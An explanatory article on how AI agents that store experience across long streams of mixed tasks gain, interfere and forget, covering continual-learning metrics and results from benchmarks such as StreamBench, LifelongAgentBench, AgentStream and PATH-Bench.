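# How deployed AI agents learn, mislead themselves and forget over long streams of mixed tasks, and how to test for it

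## What an agent carries from task to task, and how learning and forgetting are measured

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running code, querying a database, sending a message or browsing a website. Engineers call that software the harness. The ordered series of tasks an agent works through is its stream, and the agent may keep something from each task to use on later ones. Everything it keeps between tasks (notes, worked examples, saved procedures, changed instructions, changed weights) is its stored state. Some agents, which researchers call self-evolving, rewrite this state themselves after every task. The field of continual learning studies whether such learning works and what it damages. The field dates from the late 1980s and developed around much simpler neural networks.

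Suppose a company gives one agent a mix of tasks. The first is to fix a bug in the payment software. The agent spends most of an hour before it discovers that the tests fail whenever a local database is off, and it writes this down. Its next tasks are to handle a customer's refund request, find a supplier's current price on the web for a manager, and fix another bug in the same payment software.

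If the agent sees its note about the database at the start of the second repair, it saves the hour. The agent may also have drawn a broader lesson from the first repair, such as "when a step fails, try it again with a small change". That is sound advice for code, but retrying a refund that only seemed to fail can pay the customer twice. If several hundred refunds and searches come between the two repairs, the note about the database may be gone, or it may be in a file that the agent never opens.

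### Where an agent keeps its experience

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for agents that learn on the job, writes an agent's answer to a task x as f(p(x, r(M)) | θ). Here M is an external memory, r is the retriever that selects entries from it, p is the template that assembles the prompt, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The designer can update any of these four after each task.

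The most immediate place an agent keeps experience is the context window, the text that the model can process at one time. Whatever the agent has just read or done affects its next step without any extra mechanism. However, the window's contents are lost when the session ends, and a long context works less well because old material takes up room and draws the model's attention away from what matters. Harnesses manage long contexts through compaction, which replaces older text with a summary.

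An external memory outlasts the session. The harness usually converts each entry and the new task into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then copies the entries closest to the task into the prompt. Wu and colleagues copied in sixteen past cases for most of their datasets and four for the rest. A skill library works in much the same way but holds procedures, sometimes as runnable code. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) classifies a piece of text as a fact or a procedure according to whether the agent retrieves it as a fact or as an instruction. Procedures depend on assumptions, such as the version of a tool, that the libraries often don't record.

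An agent can also carry what it has learned in the harness's own instructions. The model reads them on every task without a retrieval step, so a line added there, good or bad, can affect every kind of task, including both refunds and repairs.

Lastly, a developer can train the experience into the model's weights. The agent can then use it without a lookup, but individual lessons are hard to find, date or delete. A compromise is to train adapters, which are small modules attached to an otherwise fixed model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes them as modular and reversible, but they introduce other problems. For example, the system can send a task to the wrong adapter.

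Most agents run on frozen weights because retraining is expensive and complicated, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out. Whether such an agent learns at all is disputed. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that in one important sense it does not, because an agent may accumulate thousands of self-criticisms, but every session still starts from the same model, which without those notes is as competent as it was on the first day. This is correct about the model, but an operator sees the behaviour of the whole system, which does change.

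To show that experience helped or hurt an agent, a tester needs a stateless baseline, a comparison run in which nothing carries over between tasks. If the agent's weights are frozen, the tester can restore the original agent by wiping its memory store, but if the weights have changed, the tester needs a saved copy of the old ones.

### How an agent with frozen weights forgets

*Memento-Skills* gives a formula that shows where the forgetting comes in:

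π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over the stored cases c

The left side is the chance that the agent takes action a in situation s when its memory is M. On the right, μ is the chance that the retriever picks case c, and p is the chance that the model takes action a after reading that case. Freezing the model's weights fixes p, but M and μ can still change.

In the payment bug example, with invented numbers, the model makes the right first move 90% of the time when it is given the database note and 40% of the time when it is given any other entry. Early in the stream, the retriever finds the note 80% of the time, so the chance of a right first move is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Several hundred entries later, it finds the note only 20% of the time, and the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, even though the model and the stored note haven't changed.

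Summaries, merges and clean-ups can overwrite an agent's older notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in an agent's context and silently dropped rules about how to behave. Losing rules seems more worrying than losing facts, because a missing fact tends to show up as a failed task, whereas an agent that has lost the rule "ask before refunding more than $500" will keep working with no obvious failure.

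Entries can also crowd each other out. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested this with gpt-5-mini on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On clean streams of 100 to 200 tasks, memory helped, and the rule for discarding entries made no detectable difference. Reddy then made 75% of the entries synthetic distractors. The precision of the top five retrieved entries fell from 20.2% to 12.4% in a store of unlimited size, and from 15.8% to 3.8% in one that kept only the latest fifty entries. It barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%, in a store that scored entries, partly on past usefulness, and evicted the worst. The distractors lowered precision because they recorded failures on tasks very similar to the current one. These figures measure retrieval rather than completed chores, and the distractors were added deliberately, so the results show that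 crowding out can happen more than how often it does.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for an entry that still exists but has dropped too low in the retrieval ranking to reach the model. It also describes four gates that any lesson must pass: the store must preserve it, the retriever must reach it, the model must use it, and the use must improve the result. A drop in the score does not show which gate the lesson failed to pass. Performance can also fall when the store stays the same but a different model reads it. *Learning on the Job* cites a study, MemCollab, in which giving one model's memory to another unchanged could lower the second model's score below what it achieved with no memory, because the notes contained the first model's shortcuts as well as its knowledge.

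*Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) still describes sharp losses on earlier tasks as a persistent problem when developers train language models on one task after another, so storing what an agent learns in its weights is not necessarily safer.

### Negative transfer, forgetting and out-of-date facts

Standard machine learning assumes that the examples a system learns from and those it later faces come from the same source in the same proportions. A stream breaks this assumption through distribution shift, which for an agent can be a change in the kind of task or in the facts behind the tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used image collections to create two kinds of shift. They changed the inputs by scrambling the pixels differently for every task, and separately changed the required answers by asking for new categories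 while keeping the photographs similar.

After a shift, people tend to report that "the memory made it worse", which can mean several things. If the agent handles refunds badly because it applies its retry habit from software repair, that is negative transfer, where experience from one task lowers performance on another. The agent may never have been good at refunds, so measuring the harm requires comparing it with an agent that has no repair experience. Forgetting is measured against the agent's own past performance, for example when it repaired payment bugs well in March but repairs them badly in June.

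Now suppose the company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. The agent still remembers 30 and issues a refund on day 20. It has forgotten nothing, and would get full marks on a memory test that used the old answer key. The remedies for forgetting and for outdated memories conflict, because protecting old entries reduces forgetting but also preserves outdated facts. Adding the new policy to the agent's memory may not be enough, since an agent can retrieve the current entry and still fail to notice that it cancels an older belief.

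This is one form of the stability–plasticity dilemma, the difficulty of keeping what was learned (stability) while learning what is new (plasticity). French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the problem as building a system "simultaneously sensitive to, but not radically disrupted by, new input". *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) tests the two separately in agents with stored memories. The plasticity test measures whether the agent adopts a valid, lasting update. The stability test measures whether it keeps an established fact when the newer evidence is temporary or belongs to a special case. In the refund example, the agent should adopt 14 days as the lasting rule and return to it after a one-week holiday promotion that allows 60.

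*A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds scalability as a third demand. Without a limit on resources, it would be fairly easy to escape the dilemma by storing everything and training a separate model for each task.

### From catastrophic interference to the performance matrix

The dilemma became a recognised problem for neural networks in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. In French's account, the network first mastered the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9), then learned the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old word lists when they learn new ones, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's abrupt forgetting catastrophic interference.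 They attributed it to the same feature that lets networks generalise, which is that a single set of weights holds everything, so changing the weights for one sum changes them for all the others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds the same trade-off in today's agents in "an externalized form", in notes and skill libraries instead of weights.

Later experiments found that a network that had apparently forgotten everything could often relearn the material very fast, so some of the loss was less severe than it looked. How to measure the loss was therefore an open question early on, and for a long time most papers reported only the average score over all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the system on every task, including those it has not reached yet, each time it finishes learning one. The results go into a matrix, where the entry a(i, j)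 is the score on task j after learning through task i.

For an agent, "task j" has to mean a kind of task, and the score should come from new examples of that kind. Otherwise, the agent could score well by remembering answers without having learned the skill. The numbers below are invented. Row 0 is the stateless baseline, the same agent with an empty store.

| The agent has learned from | Repairs (1) | Refunds (2) | Searches (3) |
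|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (row 0) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| repairs (row 1) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| repairs, refunds (row 2) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| repairs, refunds, searches (row 3) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With T tasks in all, average performance is the mean of the last row:

[a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T = (0.55 + 0.75 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.63

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on a task the agent has not yet met. It is the mean, over tasks 2 to T, of a(j−1, j) − a(0, j):

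[(0.40 − 0.50) + (0.45 − 0.30)] / 2 = +0.025

Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on earlier tasks, the mean over tasks 1 to T−1 of a(T, j) − a(j, j):

[(0.55 − 0.70) + (0.75 − 0.80)] / 2 = −0.10

Repairs lower the agent's performance on refunds by 0.10, but the forward figure doesn't show this loss because a gain of 0.15 on searches offsets it. Detecting negative transfer therefore requires checking the separate cells.

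Forgetting has a formula of its own, from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. They compare the final score with the best score at any earlier point in the stream, max a(l, j) − a(T, j) with l running from 1 to T−1, and average over the earlier tasks:

[(0.75 − 0.55) + (0.80 − 0.75)] / 2 = 0.125

That is more than the 0.10 of backward transfer, because the agent got slightly better at repairs while it was learning refunds and then lost that improvement as well. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, the score on the first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages, which is a loss of 0.3 by their measure and 0.2 by the older one. They also measure failure to learn, which they call intransigence, as the score of a reference model trained on all the data at once minus a(k, k). This second measure is needed because a system that never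 changes forgets nothing, but its failure to learn shows up as intransigence.

Papers often use different formulas for measures with the same name. *SWE-Bench-CL*, a benchmark for coding agents (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025), takes the best score for task j only up to stage j, which would give 0.10 in the example and leave out the later peak in repairs. Pan and colleagues describe a version that counts any improvement as zero, and note that the reference point varies between benchmarks.

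Forward transfer is defined even less consistently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract an untrained network's score from the score on a task just before learning it. That baseline makes little sense for a language agent, which can already do a good deal without experience, so Joshi and colleagues subtract the agent's own score without experience. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead takes the score just after learning a task and subtracts the score of a model trained on that task alone. If an agent given only refund tasks would score 0.85 and one given only search tasks would score 0.60, forward transfer in the example is [(0.80 − 0.85) + (0.60 − 0.60)] / 2 = −0.025, which has the opposite sign from the earlier result for the same agent.

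A single summary score loses even more information. Joshi and colleagues take the harmonic mean of plasticity (the mean of the a(j, j) entries, here 0.70) and stability (one minus forgetting, 0.90 by their formula), which is 0.79. An agent with a plasticity of 0.65 that forgot nothing would also score 0.79.

### What the first agent benchmarks measured

Language agents that learn through text existed before there was a standard test for them. In *CLIN*, Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023) built one on a frozen model. The agent kept a list of cause-and-effect statements as it worked through simulated science experiments, and this list raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks. The researchers chose these general statements because a specific note, such as a plan to look for the lamp at a particular desk, may be useless or harmful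 in another room.

*StreamBench* followed in 2024 with seven datasets, among them database queries, Python programming and medical diagnosis. The agent answers one question at a time, learns only whether the answer was right, and may update itself before the next. Averaged over three inexpensive models of the time, diagnosis accuracy rose from 52.85% with no memory to 70.56% when the agent stored its own correct answers. With a store shared by all three models, accuracy reached 83.50%. On Python problems, the bare model scored 37.70%. Storing only correct answers raised the score to 41.30%, but storing all past answers, each labelled right or wrong, lowered it to 35.47%. The wrong answers did harm even though they were labelled, but they are probably not the whole explanation for the drop, since ready-made correct examples also lowered the score, to 33.33%.

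Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, moved to tasks that take several steps: 500 on databases, 500 on an operating system and 396 on a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. They put the agent's most recent successes into its prompt and varied how many. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the results by success rate were these:

| Past successes shown | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph |
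|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.50 | out of memory |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.42 | out of memory |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.44 | out of memory |

On operating-system tasks, the agent did slightly worse with 32 past successes in its context than with none, although all were correct solutions from the same domain. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material and the limits of the context. A larger model might well handle 64 examples better, so the number of examples at which performance starts to fall should not be taken as general.

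Both benchmarks fill in the matrix cells just above the diagonal, a(j−1, j), which show how well the agent does on the next task given what came before. Neither retests the agent on earlier tasks, so their scores can show good or bad transfer but not forgetting. Joshi and colleagues proposed retesting a coding agent on all its earlier issues after every new one, which takes 1,275 attempts for a sequence of 50 issues instead of 50. In their first trials, the test software did not fit the tasks, and pass rates were mostly under 8.5%, too low to draw conclusions about memory. A side experiment found that placing an unrelated past fix in front of a new problem considerably changed the text of the model's solution, but the researchers did not check whether the changed solutions were worse.

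Wu and colleagues also reshuffled their streams five times and found that the ranking of methods mostly held, whereas in the later PATH-Bench experiment, different orders could change which agent performed best. However, Wu and colleagues only reordered questions within one dataset. *LifelongAgentBench* likewise scores databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs separately, and each sequence in *SWE-Bench-CL* stays inside a single code repository. None of these three tests puts a different kind of task, such as a refund, between two repairs.

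## One domain at a time or all mixed together: the AgentStream experiment

In August 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that does put unrelated tasks between related ones. It used 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks. Three resemble the tasks in the payment-company example: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software projects), Tau2 (customer service for a telecom company, with a simulated customer) and BrowseComp-Plus (answering research questions from a fixed collection of documents). The others are AppWorld (operating simulated apps through code), BFCL (calling software functions over several steps) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert-level academic questions).

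The AgentStream experiment tested three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each with five methods for storing experience. Every combination ran three times, each time with a different random seed, a number that determines how the tasks are shuffled.

The agents in AgentStream never found out whether their answers were right, so they had to judge their own work from error messages, tool outputs and a review of what they did. Agents in *StreamBench* did get that feedback, as did those in *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that also turns ordinary test sets into streams. Working without the feedback is harder, but closer to ordinary use, where nobody checks most of an agent's work.

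### Three arrangements of the same tasks

In the isolated arrangement, each benchmark gets its own agent, which starts with an empty store. The agent works through 50 tasks of one kind, so any gain comes from experience with similar tasks.

In the sequential arrangement, one agent works through all six benchmarks, always in the order AppWorld, BFCL, BrowseComp-Plus, HLE, SWE-bench Verified and Tau2, and keeps its stored state throughout. This is like the company having its agent repair software for a month and then moving it to the refund desk.

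In the interleaved arrangement, one agent works through all 300 tasks in shuffled order. A software bug task may come between two telecom customer service tasks, and the agent gets no signal that the kind of task has changed.

The stateless baseline is the same model with an empty store on every task, and the gain is an agent's score minus the baseline's. Yan and colleagues kept each benchmark's tasks in the same order across the three arrangements. When an agent reaches its twentieth bug, it has therefore seen the same nineteen bugs in every arrangement, and only its experience with unrelated tasks differs. Subtracting the gain in the isolated arrangement from the gain in either of the others estimates the effect of that unrelated experience.

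The sequential and interleaved streams also have the same average amount of unrelated experience before a task, 125 tasks from other benchmarks. Any difference in their results must therefore come from how they mix the tasks or from chance.

### How the five methods store experience

Yan and colleagues sort the methods into two families. ACE and Harness write experience into the agent's prompt, so the agent reads it on every task. A-Mem, ReasoningBank and AutoSkill keep experience in an external store and copy into the prompt only the entries that resemble the current task.

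Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, designed ACE to avoid "context collapse". A model that rewrites its whole memory after each task can suddenly shrink it. In their example, a memory of 18,282 tokens (word fragments) shrank to 122 tokens in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no memory. ACE instead adds separate lines to a "playbook" and leaves the older lines unchanged.

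The agent first attempts the task with the whole playbook in its prompt. Each line has a count of how often it helped and how often it misled. A second call to the model, the Reflector, reads the record of the attempt, looks for mistakes and marks as helpful, harmful or neutral the lines that the agent seems to have used. A third call, the Curator, writes new lines for whatever the playbook lacks. Zhang and colleagues also describe a step that removes near-duplicates, but according to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), ACE's released code only appends lines and does no effective pruning. The Curator in AgentStream can also only add lines. After 300 interleaved tasks, the playbook had 209 lines with Gemini, 552 with GPT-5.4 and 1,251 with Opus.

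Yan and colleagues built Harness themselves, drawing partly on *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After each task, the software calls the model a second time to read the record of the attempt, then inspect the agent's instructions, memory document and library of skills. The model may replace the instructions and the memory document once each, and may add, edit or delete any number of skills. On the next task, the agent sees the instructions and the memory document in full, but only the skills that the software retrieves. Harness is therefore partly a retrieval method, so the two families overlap.

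A-Mem comes from Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, who modelled it on the Zettelkasten, a system of linked index cards. For each new experience, the model writes keywords, tags and a one-sentence description. The system then finds the closest existing notes by the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers, e:

s(n, j) = (e_n · e_j) / (|e_n| |e_j|)

The score is 1 when two notes' vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the notes have little in common. The model decides whether to link the new note to these neighbours, and it may also rewrite their descriptions and tags. Rewriting them changes which later tasks retrieve an old note, but the note's original content stays the same. Before a new task, the system turns the task into keywords and retrieves the nearest notes, usually ten in the original paper. Xu and colleagues tested A-Mem on questions about long conversations,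 so using it for a stream of agent tasks is new.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short strategies, each with a title, a description and a few sentences of advice. The system retrieves the strategies closest to the task before the agent attempts it. A model then judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The system draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and simply adds them to the store. In AgentStream, each attempt yields at most three items, and the judge must mark doubtful cases as failures. The reason given in the prompt is that "a false success is more harmful than a false failure", because the agent would learn from it.

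AutoSkill stores longer procedures. It rewrites the task as a one-line search query and retrieves matching skills. After the attempt, the model extracts any procedure that looks reusable, compares it with the most similar skill in the library, and adds it, merges it or discards it. *AutoSkill* (2026) prints a skill for rewriting text that consists largely of prohibitions, including one against asking for clarification. That rule makes sense for rewriting a sentence, but it would be a poor one for a customer service agent that doesn't yet know which phone is broken.

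### What the agents gained and lost

The average gains were small, at 1.37 points in the isolated arrangement, 0.75 in the sequential and 0.90 in the interleaved. Each arrangement had 45 runs, one for each combination of model, method and seed. In the isolated arrangement, 34 runs beat the baseline, compared with 28 in each of the others. So even when every task was of the same kind, about a quarter of the runs did no better with memory than without it.

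Gains varied more between methods than between arrangements. The table gives each method's gain in points, averaged over the three models. The last two columns show the gains in the other arrangements minus the isolated gain.

| Method | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved | Effect of unrelated tasks, sequential | Effect of unrelated tasks, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 | −0.02 | −3.54 |
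| Harness | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 | −2.77 | −0.90 |
| A-Mem | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 | −0.22 | +0.29 |
| ReasoningBank | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 | −0.32 | +1.01 |
| AutoSkill | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 | +0.26 | +0.79 |
| All five | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 | −0.62 | −0.47 |

ACE had the best result in the isolated arrangement and the worst in the interleaved one. All three retrieval methods did best when the tasks were mixed. Yan and colleagues explain this by how tightly each method ties experience to the prompt. An ACE agent that sees only one kind of task builds up precise advice that fits the next task, but in a mixed stream it has to read advice about software while serving a customer. A retrieval method leaves most unrelated entries in the store, and Yan and colleagues suggest that varied tasks also help it form generally useful lessons. They recommend prompt-based methods for streams with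 one kind of task and retrieval for mixed streams.

Interleaving does seem to harm ACE, which scored lower interleaved than isolated in seven of the nine pairs of runs. The clearest case is Opus on Tau2, where the baseline with no playbook was 80%. The three seeds scored 90%, 96% and 94% with an isolated ACE playbook, and 78%, 76% and 62% with an interleaved one. All three interleaved runs fell below the baseline, which is negative transfer.

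The explanation is less certain, because ACE lost almost nothing in the sequential arrangement. Opus averaged 91.3% there, even though an agent starting on Tau2 has a playbook full of advice from 250 unrelated tasks. If irrelevant lines in the prompt were enough to cause the loss, they should have caused it there too. Perhaps a block of recent lines about the current kind of task helps the model ignore the rest, whereas in a shuffled stream the useful lines are scattered among the others. Or perhaps the Curator writes vaguer advice when each attempt it reads is of a different kind. Nobody has tested either idea yet.

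The methods also give the agent different instructions. With ACE, the agent is told to read the playbook carefully and apply relevant strategies. With ReasoningBank, it is told to consider at every step whether to use each item, and with AutoSkill, to ignore any skill that does not directly match the task. Some of the advantage credited to retrieval may come from the more selective instructions in ReasoningBank and AutoSkill. A simple way to test this would be to run ACE with AutoSkill's instruction.

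*RIZZ* (2026) proposes a remedy that keeps the playbooks but divides them up. Its agent has separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for broader families and for all tasks, and a rule should move to a broader playbook only if evidence from several groups supports it. The retry rule from the refund example would therefore stay with the software repairs until there was evidence that it worked elsewhere. However, the agent must recognise what kind of task it has been given, and a wrong guess would bring up the wrong playbook.

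Harm also occurred outside mixed streams. With isolated A-Mem, Opus scored 28%, 26% and 28% on HLE, compared with a baseline of 38%. HLE covers dozens of academic disciplines, so an agent that works through only this benchmark still meets very different kinds of questions, and a note from a chemistry problem may not help with one in classics.

### How much of this is chance

The differences between arrangements are about half a point, and the results vary considerably between seeds. The average isolated gains with the three seeds were 1.13, 0.71 and 2.26 points. The sequential gains were lower with every seed, at 0.52, 0.43 and 1.30. The interleaved gains were 0.51, 1.13 and 1.05, so interleaving beat isolation with the second seed. Yan and colleagues also conclude that interleaving generally works better than a sequential order, and it did in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and method.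 But its average advantage is 0.15 points, and the sequential stream did better with the first and third seeds.

AppWorld allows a more direct check because it comes first in the sequential stream. The agent starts with an empty store and gets the same tasks in the same order as in the isolated arrangement, so its AppWorld scores in the two arrangements should differ only by chance. Across the 45 pairs of runs, they differ by about 2.4 points on average. In one pair, Harness with Gemini, the scores were 36.0% and 43.0%.

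Tau2 scores are far less stable. GPT-5.4 with isolated A-Mem scored 12%, 54% and 84% with three different seeds, although only the order of the 50 tasks changed. Four of the Tau2 averages have a standard deviation above 20 points, and with 50 tasks per benchmark, even an ordinary score can easily move by several points.

Some of the headline figures depend on these unstable cells. About two thirds of A-Mem's interleaved gain of 2.22 points comes from GPT-5.4 on Tau2, which rose from 50% to an average of 76%. Sequential Harness's average loss of 0.86 points comes from two low scores. Gemini scored 28% on BFCL with one seed and 68% with the other two, while Opus scored 42% on Tau2 with one seed and 94% and 86% with the others. If those two low scores had been in line with the other seeds, the average would have been a gain of about 0.8 points.

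Such results may be more than noise, though, because Harness can replace an agent's instructions outright, and one bad replacement could spoil every task that follows. For an operator, a method that usually helps a little but occasionally fails badly is different from one that always does slight harm, yet the two can have the same average score. Finding out whether bad replacements caused the failed runs would require reading the instructions stored in those runs.

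The baseline is also uncertain. Its scores in the tables are identical for all three seeds, so Yan and colleagues seem to have run it only once per model. If a model happened to do badly in that run, every method would appear to help it.

Another limit is that the sequential stream always runs the benchmarks in the same order. AppWorld comes first, so the experiment cannot show how experience from the other benchmarks affects it. Tau2, the least stable benchmark, comes last, when the agent has accumulated the most unrelated experience. A fall in the Tau2 score could come from the length of the history, the particular benchmarks before it, or Tau2 itself. Running the six benchmarks in several orders would separate these possible causes.

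The agents also never returned to an earlier benchmark, so AgentStream, like *StreamBench* and *LifelongAgentBench*, can show interference with new tasks but not forgetting. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* describes a benchmark that supports interleaved streams and measures retention and forgetting.

### Which models benefit

Yan and colleagues draw their boldest conclusion about the models. The gains in this table are averages over the five methods.

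| Model | Baseline score | Isolated gain | Sequential gain | Interleaved gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

GPT-5.4 beat its baseline in only 4 of the 15 combinations of method and arrangement, whereas Gemini did so in 14 and Opus in 13. The choice of method also mattered most for GPT-5.4. Averaged over the three arrangements, its best and worst methods were 5.3 points apart, compared with 2.0 for Gemini and 0.9 for Opus. A-Mem was the best method for GPT-5.4 and the worst for Gemini. It also raised GPT-5.4's cost per task to nearly six times the baseline.

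The proposed explanation is that an agent needs some early successes to learn from experience. An agent that solves many of its early tasks stores good lessons, which help it solve more, while one that mostly fails stores mostly failures and learns little from them. A very strong model has less left to learn, so the mid-strength model gains most.

GPT-5.4's scores on the separate benchmarks don't fit this explanation well. On AppWorld, its baseline of 44.6% was the highest of the three models, so by this account it should have had plenty of good experience to store. But its score fell in all 15 combinations, by about 6 points on average. Opus started lower, at 41.2%, and improved in 14 of 15. On HLE, GPT-5.4 answered only one of the 50 questions correctly (2%) without memory, so it had almost no successes to learn from, yet it improved in all 15 combinations, to about 8% on average.

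GPT-5.4's HLE baseline is oddly low, given that Gemini scored 52% on the same questions and Opus 38%. GPT-5.4 can fix 62% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so it is unlikely to be that much worse than its rivals at academic questions, and the set-up may be partly at fault. For example, the agent may have stopped too early or submitted its answers in the wrong form, and then picked up a note that corrected this. GPT-5.4 averaged 9.5 steps and $0.30 per task, while Gemini averaged 21.1 steps and $4.04. The models also ran at different settings, with Opus at high reasoning effort and the other two at medium. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking of the models applies to this set-up and might change in another.

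The comparison between Gemini and Opus depends mostly on one benchmark for each model. About three quarters of Gemini's average gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where it rose from a baseline of 34% to about 44%. About nine tenths of Opus's average gain comes from Tau2, where it rose from a baseline of 80% to about 87%. Across the other five benchmarks, Gemini gained an average of roughly 0.8 points and Opus 0.1. The two large gains may well be real, because searching documents and handling phone faults both involve procedures that an agent can reuse. They may also reflect two unlucky baseline runs, and repeating the baseline a few times would have shown whether they did.

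There is better evidence that models of medium strength gain the most. Lin and colleagues tested six models as agents on three benchmarks, using a harness that a model updates between batches of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the small open model Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained 4.4 points. The larger Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained only 2.6. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues had three different models write the updates and reported the best result for each agent. The pattern is also less clear elsewhere. On SkillsBench, which tests the use of written skills, Qwen3-235B gained 1.1 points and Opus 4.6 gained 5.8.

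AgentStream also looked at why the weakest model gained so little. Qwen3-32B opened a stored skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it did open one, it followed the advice 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. Its adherence to the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.52 just after opening the skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus 4.6 went from 0.89 to 0.80.

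These failures probably do not account for GPT-5.4's losses. AgentStream's software puts the retrieved skills into the prompt, so the agent does not have to open them, and GPT-5.4 is far more capable than Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.4 may instead write and maintain its skills poorly. Under Harness, in the interleaved stream, it added 181 skills and edited only 5, whereas Opus added 492 and made 460 edits, so a bad lesson from GPT-5.4 was more likely to stay as first written. But Lin and colleagues found that it hardly matters which model writes the updates. When they varied the writer and kept the agents the same, the agents' scores with the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and updates from a very small model, Qwen3.5-9B, were about as useful as those from Opus 4.6.

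OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since the experiment. If the pattern in Lin and colleagues' results holds, the newer models should gain less from stored experience on the same six benchmarks, because they already solve more of the tasks without it. Stored experience could still lower their scores, since Opus 4.7 had the highest baseline of the three models tested but lost 8 points on Tau2 with an interleaved playbook.

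## Helpful and harmful histories: the PATH-Bench experiment

The AgentStream experiment mixed tasks without regard to how they affect one another, so its averages combine experience that helped with experience that harmed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *PATH-Bench*. They estimated which tasks help or harm which others, gave agents long histories of mostly helpful or mostly harmful tasks, and repeatedly tested each agent on the same probe task along the way.

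### The same tasks in a different order

The work began with a pilot in which four agents worked through the same 50 tasks from *LifelongAgentBench* in two orders, with three random seeds for each order. Clin, which keeps a list of cause-and-effect statements, had the best average score in one order and the worst in the other. In both orders, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which saves reusable procedures, scored higher than HippoRAG-v2, and HippoRAG-v2 scored higher than BGE-M3 RAG. The last two are retrieval systems that copy stored records of past tasks into the prompt.

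The whole change in the ranking therefore comes from one agent. Yang and colleagues report only ranks for the pilot, and if four agents score close together, chance results on a few tasks could move one from first place to last.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They ran AWM and ReasoningBank with GPT-5-mini on WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks. ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8% to 56.3% in the benchmark's default order, but lowered it by an average of 4.5 percentage points in shuffled orders. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard, so the agent probably begins by storing successes.

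Ye and colleagues also repeated identical runs three times. On the 180 GitLab website tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart for the agent without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. The 1.5-point gain in the default order was not statistically significant, but the loss in the shuffled orders is less likely to be noise.

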